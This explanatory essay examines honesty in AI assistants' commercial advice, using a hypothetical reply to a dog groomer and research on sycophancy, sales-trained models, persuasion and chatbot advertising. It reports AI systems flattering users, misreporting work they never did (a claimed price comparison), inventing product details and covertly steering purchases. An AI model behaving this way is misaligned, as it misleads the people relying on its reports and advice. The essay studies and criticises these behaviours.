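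Users who know that nobody can be certain about the future can still take "will" to mean "very likely", and this user asked because they wanted to know how likely a profit was. The company's best defense is that users will treat "will" as an opinion because nobody knows the future. That defense has some force, and it makes (B) a harder case than the 40% figure in (D). A profit at the end of the year wouldn't show that the sentence was justified, since it could have been a lucky guess.

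Sentence (E), "I have compared its prices with three rivals", is the clearest falsehood in the reply. It describes something the assistant has supposedly already done, so we can check it without waiting for an outcome or estimating a probability. "Compared", "prices" and "three" have ordinary meanings that leave little room to read the sentence as mere enthusiasm, and the session record shows no comparison. Even the 40% figure in (D) could turn out to be right by luck, but no fact about PawBook or its rivals could make (E) true.

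(E) is false whatever the assistant's motives, because it made no comparison of any kind. If its working notes had listed four prices from its training data, the company could have defended (E) as literally true, although most users would assume that the prices were current.

The falsehood is clear to anyone who has the record, but the groomer may not have it. Some assistants display their searches, and a user who saw none could become suspicious. Without that display, the groomer would have to redo the comparison to discover that the rivals were cheaper, and even then wouldn't know whether the assistant had done the comparison.

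### Does honesty require constant hedging?

An assistant that put "perhaps" in every sentence would be tiresome, and its users would soon stop noticing the word and might stop listening to the advice. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) summarizes earlier research in which hedges made arguments seem less sound and their authors less credible. A company could reasonably worry that users would leave a careful assistant for one that sounds confident.

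But constant hedging scores poorly on this section's measures too. If an assistant says "I'm not sure" about both the boiling point of water and next year's profits, its wording has an AUC of 0.5, the same as the assistant that attaches 73% to everything. Underconfidence also leads people to ignore good answers. The experiments support expressing doubt only where the model is uncertain, which leaves most well-known facts unhedged.

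People also don't always dislike hedges. According to *From Delays to Densities*, readers trusted hedged descriptions of medical research more than unhedged ones, perhaps because they didn't expect certainty there. A forecast about a new business seems closer to medical research than to trivia.

A good hedge can make an answer more useful by showing what the uncertainty depends on. Instead of (B), the assistant could say, "If you spend $2,400 a month on the van and insurance and clear $40 per dog, you'll need 60 dogs a month to break even." Without promising a profit, this lets the groomer check whether 60 dogs a month is realistic before signing anything.

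Reports of work rarely need hedging. "I may have compared its prices" would be absurd, since the assistant either compared them or didn't. The honest replacement for (E) is "I haven't compared its prices with any rivals", which is just as short, contains no hedge, and shows the groomer what to do next.

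## Praise and agreement

Anyone with the session record can show that (E) is false. Sentence (A), "This is a brilliant plan", is harder to check, and it may be the one the groomer most hoped to read. If the plan is ordinary, (A) is sycophancy, which takes three main forms:

- Praise of work. The assistant calls the plan brilliant because the user wrote it.
- Agreement with a false belief. The user says that a mobile groomer doesn't need insurance, and the assistant goes along with it.
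- Approval of conduct. The user intends to copy their employer's client list before leaving, and the assistant says they deserve a head start.

Someone can check a claim about insurance by looking up the rules. There is no such reference for brilliance, and people disagree about conduct, so researchers had to find other ways to measure overstated praise and agreement.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

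Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on math solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants gave the same work more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it.

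The assistants also gave up correct answers. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

To find out why, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

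The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned both preferences. The researchers had it score answers to people who believed a common misconception. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the truth higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each false answer. The results suggest that training on approval can reward honesty, but mainly when the honest answer is also well written.

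Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training began, so approval isn't the whole explanation. Imitating human text and sample answers probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines the data from each stage, including worked math and coding examples that seem unrelated to flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

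The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't measure sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The company relied on users' approval twice, first to train the model and then to judge whether the training had worked.

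By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the withdrawn version's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

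OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to hands-on testers. It also said that problems such as deception could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It called its explanation of the causes an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed.

### Whose side the model takes

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but older and newer models also flatter people. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. On 3,027 requests for advice, they compared the models' answers with answers from Reddit users and professional columnists:

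| What the answer does | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

These figures don't all measure overstatement. For example, a woman with a baby asked how to be more confident when making friends. A human told her to join a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek's model began by assuring her that her feelings were "completely normal", which probably misled nobody.

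To test approval, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged the narrator not to be at fault in every story. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, then asked the models for a verdict on both versions. In 48% of conflicts, on average, the models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong.

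Honest mistakes could explain some of this. Suppose a model reaches the right verdict with probability $a$ on either version, and its errors are independent. It clears both parties when it is right about the original and wrong about the rewrite, which has a probability of

$$a(1-a) \le 0.25.$$

Individual models differed widely from the average. A model that is right 80% of the time would clear both parties in 16% of conflicts, so the results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash (both 15%) and GPT-5 (22%) are compatible with unbiased mistakes. The results for GPT-4o (40%) and Llama-3-8B (68%) are not, unless the errors were strongly linked.

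Users can reduce some of this flattery by describing their situation in the third person. When the researchers rewrote stories by people at fault this way, the gap between how often GPT-4o and humans offered emotional validation fell from 76 to 32 percentage points, with GPT-4o still offering more. It also still accepted the narrator's framing too readily. The groomer might get a more sober answer by asking about "someone's plan", but should still ask what assumptions the plan depends on.

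### Effects on judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how such answers affect the people who read them. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of the narrator's conduct. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much approval changed ratings on a seven-point scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

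| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (+62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 (+43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (+25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

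People still preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the model again. A developer that measures success by ratings or return visits would therefore see flattery as an improvement.

People trusted replies labeled as AI less than those labeled as human, but approval influenced them just as much. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people described the critical model this way about as often. These findings weaken any defense of AI praise that depends on users discounting it.

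However, the comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery alone. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so they compared approval with condemnation and had no neutral chatbot. Some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves. The live chats were also about deliberately ambiguous conflicts, where some participants may have been right. All participants lived in the US, and the study measured what they intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

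### Measurements from 2026

The models in both studies are now old. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise in proportion to merit. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

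Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The 9% figure isn't comparable with the 48% from the Reddit stories because the two tests count different things. The breakdown by subject is more informative than the total, because it shows that Claude flattered people most on subjects where they can't easily check an answer.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests whether models change their answers for good reasons. Models varied substantially in how well they resisted pressure, and a model that readily accepted corrections didn't necessarily distinguish good ones from bad ones. An assistant that never backs down would avoid sycophancy but also ignore a user who correctly points out an error in its arithmetic.

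A model's sycophancy can also depend on how people reach it. Researchers often send questions through an API, a direct connection for software, while most users type into an app that may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two, using 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 matched pairs of stories. A low sycophancy score through the API doesn't guarantee that app users get equally frank answers.

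### When "brilliant" misleads

A court would probably treat the word "brilliant" as puffery, because nobody can say exactly where a good plan becomes a brilliant one. But an opinion can imply facts about its basis. An adviser's praise often implies that the adviser has considered the plan and would not have said the same of a bad one.

The second implication is what makes praise useful. Suppose 30% of the plans that users describe are good. One assistant calls 60% of good plans brilliant and 10% of bad ones. When it praises a plan, the chance that the plan is good rises to

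$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 72\%.$$

Another assistant praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, so its praise raises the chance that a plan is good only from 30% to 31%. Both assistants use the same words, and a user who sees one answer can't tell which assistant they have. If the user reasonably takes the second assistant's praise for the first's, they have a false belief about how much evidence that praise provides, even if their plan is good.

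Whether users take it that way depends on the setting. If the groomer asks for help with a logo and mentions the business in passing, "Brilliant plan!" is ordinary politeness. The groomer didn't ask for an assessment and would have trouble persuading anyone that it was reasonable to sign a lease because of the compliment.

Now suppose they paste in the whole plan and write, "Be honest. What's wrong with it?" They have asked the assistant to leave politeness aside, so replying "This is a brilliant plan" implies that it looked for serious problems and found none. If the plan lists fixed costs of $2,400 a month and expects 40 dogs at $40 each, the business will lose $800 a month, which the assistant could have found with simple arithmetic. The praise implies an assessment that the assistant either didn't make or didn't report, and leaving out the loss is as misleading as calling the plan brilliant.

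In a third conversation, the groomer asks whether to borrow $30,000 against their house to start the business, and the assistant opens with (A). In reply to that question, (A) means something close to "yes". A sound answer would depend on the groomer's savings, other debts and the terms of the loan. If the assistant doesn't know these, it can't have made the assessment that its answer implies, however good the plan is. The decision is also important enough to make the praise material.

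An assistant processes every word of a plan before answering, but that doesn't show that the plan's quality affected the answer. Testers can check this by giving the assistant both good and bad plans. They can also keep the plan the same and replace "I wrote this" with "my competitor wrote this". If the praise disappears, it depended on who the user said had written the plan.

Praise can also affect people's decisions to buy the assistant itself. If people return to a flattering model because they think it gives better advice, a regulator could argue that the flattery misrepresents the quality of what they are paying for. The experiments support the idea that people return for this reason, since participants rated the approving model higher and were more willing to use it again, but don't show that anyone would pay more for it.

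### The case for warmth

People who share a plan don't always want it judged. Someone who has just lost their job and describes a plan to start again may need encouragement to get through the week, and a list of weaknesses could stop them before they have learned enough to fix any. Early plans are often bad and improve with work. A friend who calls an early plan "brilliant" may be supporting the person more than judging the plan, and both of them may understand this.

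Some sycophancy tests also penalize kindness. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes ELEPHANT because acknowledging a user's feelings raises a reply's sycophancy score. The researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that did well on ELEPHANT, but most of them failed the paper's own test of whether the validation suited the situation. A developer who trained only for a low ELEPHANT score could end up with an assistant that responds coldly to a bereaved person.

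Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in *ELEPHANT* that validation can be appropriate, and they found it hard to remove only the excess. When they told models to be less validating where appropriate, the models tended to do so in nearly every answer or in almost none.

But their experiments on advice suggest that warmth doesn't have to mislead. The approval affected whether people thought they were right and whether they wanted to repair the relationship, while a warm tone made no significant difference to either. An assistant can therefore be kind about the groomer's hopes and still be accurate about the money: "I can see how much care you've put into this. On these numbers you'd lose $800 a month, so let's see whether you could fit in 20 more dogs."

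This justifies a good deal of encouragement that Reddit commenters would leave out, as long as the assistant doesn't present it as an assessment, but it doesn't justify (A) when a user asks for a frank review.

### Companies' rules and the states' demands

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules against flattery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Under the Spec, an assistant asked for criticism should act as a sounding board rather than hand out praise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had "an entire section" against sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, which was itself sycophantic. A published rule is therefore weak evidence of what a model does.

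Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, makes honesty part of being "broadly ethical". It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it treats deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty. It also rules out white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. If Claude thinks the groomer's plan will probably fail, it may wish the groomer luck or praise a part that works, but it may not call the plan brilliant, even in small talk.

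This is much stricter than the law on puffery, which would excuse the small talk. Such rules could also make it harder for a company to defend itself by claiming puffery, because telling the public that its assistant doesn't flatter gives users a reason to take the assistant's praise seriously.

State officials want more than voluntary rules. On December 9, 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general from across the US (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter cites reports linking chatbots to suicides, a murder-suicide and hospitalizations for psychosis, and describes sexual and violent conversations with children.

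The attorneys general warned that such outputs may violate state laws against deceptive practices and defective products, among others. They also called sycophancy a "dark pattern", a design that impairs people's ability to make their own choices. The letter made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. Among other things, the companies should:

- test models for harmful sycophancy before release and publish the results
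- train the people who rate answers to recognize it
- keep decisions about safety separate from those about revenue
- let independent auditors examine their models
- recall a model if they can't stop dangerous outputs
- display a permanent warning on the screen where users type
- notify users who have received potentially harmful sycophantic answers

The letter is not a ruling, and its definitions are broad. It counts any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user" as delusional, which would include a wrong answer about the size of a phone screen. Its examples are also far more serious than undeserved praise for a business plan.

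Several of the demands would still help the groomer. Training raters addresses one cause of sycophancy, and OpenAI's experience shows why companies should test for it before release. The permanent warning looks weaker, since people in the experiments were no less influenced when they knew an AI had written the reply. Notifying users individually seems more promising. If the groomer learned before signing the lease that last week's version had called nearly every plan brilliant, they would know which answer to distrust.

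## AI systems that sell and persuade

An assistant that calls a weak plan brilliant may do so only because people rewarded praise during its training. But when a company trains or instructs a model to sell, the reward depends on what the listener buys, so the company profits directly from any exaggeration the listener believes.

### Learning from customers' choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers. Each model read descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon and wrote one-paragraph pitches for them, with instructions to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

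GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read two pitches, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models with two methods. One taught a model to imitate the pitch that most customers had chosen. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments.

Each trained model competed against its original version on 1,024 new products. The table shows how often the simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch (50% would mean no improvement) and how many pitches an automated checker flagged as misrepresentation.

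| Model and training | Choices won | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms: flagged pitches went from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27.

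GPT-4o checked the pitches. It was given each pitch with the product description and asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimized conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, which is an indirect way to ask whether a pitch is accurate. In a test on 20 pitches, GPT-4o caught eight of the ten that people considered misrepresentation and flagged none of the other ten. Ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, and false alarms at that rate would account for a good part of the totals in the table.

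El and Zou ran the checker three times. In two of those runs, it flagged the same share of pitches from Llama before and after training on choices and comments. But when they repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation again rose in all four versions, most clearly in Llama trained on choices and comments, where it went from 2.44% to 3.58%. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that this training increases misrepresentation, but weak evidence of how much.

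### From "high-quality materials" to silicone

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The original model's pitch described the case as protection for the watch and made no claim about the material. After training on choices, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials". After training on choices and comments, it advertised a "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description didn't mention silicone.

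A court would probably call "high-quality materials" puffery. "Silicone" is a factual claim that the model had no basis for, so the FTC could treat it as deceptive even if the case is silicone. The three pitches, which came from different versions of a model, show how similar vague praise and an invented fact can be, since both tell shoppers something good about the material, which is what they want to hear.

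The simulated customers never received the case, so they couldn't penalize the invented detail by returning it or leaving a bad review. They also couldn't look up the material elsewhere. El and Zou acknowledge that real buyers might penalize made-up details. The customers also had to choose one of the two pitches, so the experiment measured which pitch won, not whether anyone would have bought a case. A company that trained its model on sales minus returns would discourage the silicone claim. It would do much less to discourage a false claim about how long the case lasts, because few buyers would find out in time to return it.

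El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to people. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained on choices and comments, almost the same share as among simulated customers. But only 38 people made those choices, and the statistical test treated every choice as independent. Participants also couldn't inspect the products, so their choices confirm that the pitches were more appealing but don't show whether buyers would have stayed satisfied.

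### Buying a book from a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested persuasion on 2,012 ebook readers in the US, who picked a book from a catalog of well-liked titles and expected to receive it. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

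Participants either used a search page or talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, they reported whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favored. The last column shows the average share of these guesses that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no steering as zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
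|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large one. The five models had similar effects. Persuasion was less effective when it was hidden because the models toned down their tactics.

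The chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book, but rarely for other books. Fabrication was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, and next most likely when it tailored its pitch to them. These are only associations, because the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that banning false statements would leave much of the effect in place. A true warning about a rival book can still mislead if the sponsored book deserves the same warning.

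The participants didn't seem to regret their choices much. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book was about five percentage points lower after they learned which books were sponsored. An unexpected novel from a list of popular ones may be just as enjoyable, but a groomer with an unsuitable booking app could lose clients.

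The result for the labels needs some caution because participants weren't randomly assigned to the chatbot with labels or the same chatbot without them. Those in the labeled condition took part about two weeks later. The drop of 5.7 points wasn't statistically significant, but a somewhat larger benefit from labels would also fit the data.

Steering can also cost the buyer money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models. After a gentle nudge from the operator, most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

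### Persuasion with facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models which position to argue for and measured participants' agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

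A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive on political issues than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The difference between conversations and static messages matters because puffery law developed around static messages, though it may not be the same for purchases as for political opinions.

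Facts were more persuasive than storytelling or moral appeals. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. But models that used more facts also made more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

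The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, its output contained more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a byproduct of packing a conversation with claims. A company that asks its assistant only for a detailed and convincing pitch could therefore end up with false advertising.

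Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who had money at stake. Some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz for a reward, and others earned money by persuading them to give particular answers. Claude played the same role as the paid persuaders. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

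| | Claude | Paid people |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed it toward the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers followed it toward the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Correct answers with honest persuasion | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Correct answers with misleading persuasion | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised scores more than people did when it was honest and lowered them more when it wasn't. Its advantage may have come partly from extreme words such as "completely" and "totally". The researchers analyzed five features of its language together, and only the frequency of such words helped explain the difference.

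Claude's advantage over the paid human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 percentage points at the first question to roughly four at the tenth. After people confidently recognized that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A second model, DeepSeek V3, was no more persuasive than the human persuaders overall, though it was better at misleading quiz takers. The human persuaders were ordinary participants who typed about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70, and professional salespeople might have done better.

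### Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. OpenAI shows them to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not on the more expensive plans.

An ad appears in a separate box below ChatGPT's answer. According to *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), OpenAI replaced the label "Sponsored" with "Ad" in June and moved it from the top left of the box to the right side of each ad. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company selects ads by relevance to the conversation and by advertisers' bids. It can also use past chats if users allow personalization. It doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics.

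A language model helps run ChatGPT's ad system. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that it works out what a user wants over several messages, runs the auction and places the ad. OpenAI promises that a separate model writes the answers and that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" them. This promise is a factual claim that many users would care about, so it would be deceptive if false.

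Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* reported in January 2026 that Google was still keeping ads out of its Gemini app. Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 50,000 prompts that found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in ChatGPT, about as often as in Google's AI Mode.

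Newer ad formats blur the boundary between an ad and an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser. The journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Sponsored Agents are the closest commercial equivalent to the labeled chatbot that persuaded 55.5% of its users to choose a sponsored book.

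Ads can also come from the outside services that assistants use to look things up. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found that some services using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, insert ads into the results they return. The assistant may then repeat a paid claim as its own finding, even if its developer has sold no ads.

### Four assumptions behind tolerance of puffery

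Courts' tolerance of puffery makes most sense under four conditions:

- The listener knows that someone is selling.
- Everyone sees the same claim.
- The parties deal at arm's length, so each looks after its own interests.
- The exaggeration is easy to recognize.

A billboard meets all four fairly well, but a conversation with a model may meet some or none, depending on who runs the model and what the user asked for.

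#### Knowing that someone is selling

Drivers know that somebody paid for a billboard, but only 22.3% of the people who talked to the unlabeled persuasive chatbot about books noticed any steering. *Ads for Agents* cites research in which users often missed ads in chatbot answers even with a disclosure.

A separate box, like the one in ChatGPT, is easier to understand because it shows which words an advertiser paid for. A Sponsored Agent also makes the seller's role fairly clear. But the book experiment suggests that knowing about a sponsor doesn't make people discount the pitch much. Experiments on ordinary advertising have also found that many people believe puffery even though they know who wrote it.

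An assistant can also exaggerate the merits of a product that nobody has paid it to promote. The user then has less reason to doubt the praise, because they are right to think that nobody is trying to sell them anything.

#### One claim for everyone

When a company shows everyone the same slogan, its rivals can challenge it and journalists can test it. Pizza Hut, for example, could find the Papa John's advertisements that compared ingredients. But PawBook's rivals can't see what an assistant told one dog groomer. Even the text of a ChatGPT ad may vary, since 최 reports that OpenAI is introducing a feature that adapts the text to the conversation.

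The variation matters more because outsiders can't see the tailored claims than because those claims are especially persuasive. In the political experiments, giving models information about the listener raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Tailoring seemed to matter more for books, perhaps because a reader's favorite genre is more useful to know than a voter's age.

A company can solve part of this problem by searching its records for every conversation that mentioned PawBook. A car dealer, by contrast, has no transcript of what its staff said on the lot. If regulators and courts can obtain the company's chatbot records, they may be able to examine a chatbot's sales talk more thoroughly than a salesperson's.

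#### Dealing at arm's length

Learned Hand excused the praise of vacuum cleaners because the buyer of the business could investigate for himself. But the groomer asked the assistant for advice and told it about their savings, their van and their doubts. Few buyers would volunteer that information to a salesperson, who would find it very useful.

People can learn to be wary of an AI system's advice. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful, and they became more skeptical of Claude after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer. But they had to recognize the mistake first, and someone who asks about booking software because they know little about it may never notice one.

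This assumption holds better for an agent on PawBook's own website than for a general assistant. A visitor to the website has come to a seller and can reasonably be expected to compare other apps. Someone who asks a general assistant may have gone to it for that comparison.

#### Recognizing the exaggeration

"The best booking app around" is easy to recognize as exaggeration. The tactics most closely linked to shoppers choosing sponsored books were harder to spot because they involved saying less about the alternatives. A shopper who reads a lukewarm description can't tell whether the book is dull or the chatbot is promoting another one.

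False details are no easier to notice, because one like "silicone" looks exactly like an accurate detail from the product description. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in an average political conversation, and hardly anyone would check them all.

The law doesn't excuse invented facts or misleading omissions as puffery. In practice, though, a court or regulator may concentrate on the superlatives, which are easy to find, and miss the parts of the conversation that changed the buyer's mind.

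### Human sales staff

Human salespeople also tailor what they say. A good car salesperson notices one customer's child seat and talks about safety, then praises the engine to the next customer. The law has long dealt with such conversations. For example, the FTC acted on what Peacock Buick's staff had told customers individually.

Models aren't clearly more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found almost no overall difference. The standardized effect was 0.02, where zero means equal persuasiveness and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Results varied with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

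A strong objection to a special law against AI persuasion is that the existing test for deception already covers a false statement to one customer, whether a person or an AI makes it. Persuasion can also be honest and useful, as it was when Claude argued for the right answers in the quiz.

The comparison with a human salesperson works less well as a defense of puffery, because customers know a salesperson works for the shop, while an AI assistant may claim to be independent. A clerk who posed as another customer would lose that defense too.

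AI systems also differ from human salespeople in scale. A clerk who starts exaggerating affects only their own customers, while an update to a model changes its conversations with everybody. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

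### If PawBook's maker has paid

Suppose PawBook's maker has paid for the recommendation in the five-sentence reply and the assistant doesn't disclose the payment. The omission is probably deceptive by itself, even if PawBook is an excellent app, because the FTC's disclosure rule for paid endorsers also covers vague opinions.

The payment matters most for sentence (C), "PawBook is the best booking app around". Without it, the company could argue that (C) was a sincere but vague opinion, but the payment makes (C) an advertisement that the user mistakes for independent advice.

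Sentences (D) and (E) were already misleading. The invented 40% reduction in missed appointments is now an advertising claim without evidence. The invented price comparison does additional harm because it gives the user a neutral explanation for a paid recommendation.

Even (A) and (B), which don't mention PawBook, help to sell it. They call the plan brilliant and predict a profit, and a groomer who abandons the plan has no use for booking software. PawBook's maker may never have asked for this, but a model trained to increase sales could learn to do it anyway, because people who feel optimistic about their business are more likely to subscribe.

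Disclosure repairs only some of these problems:

| What the company changes | What it corrects | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adds "Sponsored" next to PawBook's name | The hidden payment for (C) | The 40% figure, the invented comparison, and praise of the plan that helps sell the app |
| Adds "PawBook's maker paid for this, and I haven't compared other apps" and deletes (E) | The hidden payment and the invented comparison | The 40% figure and praise of the plan that helps sell the app |
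| Moves (C) to a labeled ad below an answer that no advertiser can influence | The confusion of advertising with advice | Anything the answer itself overstates |

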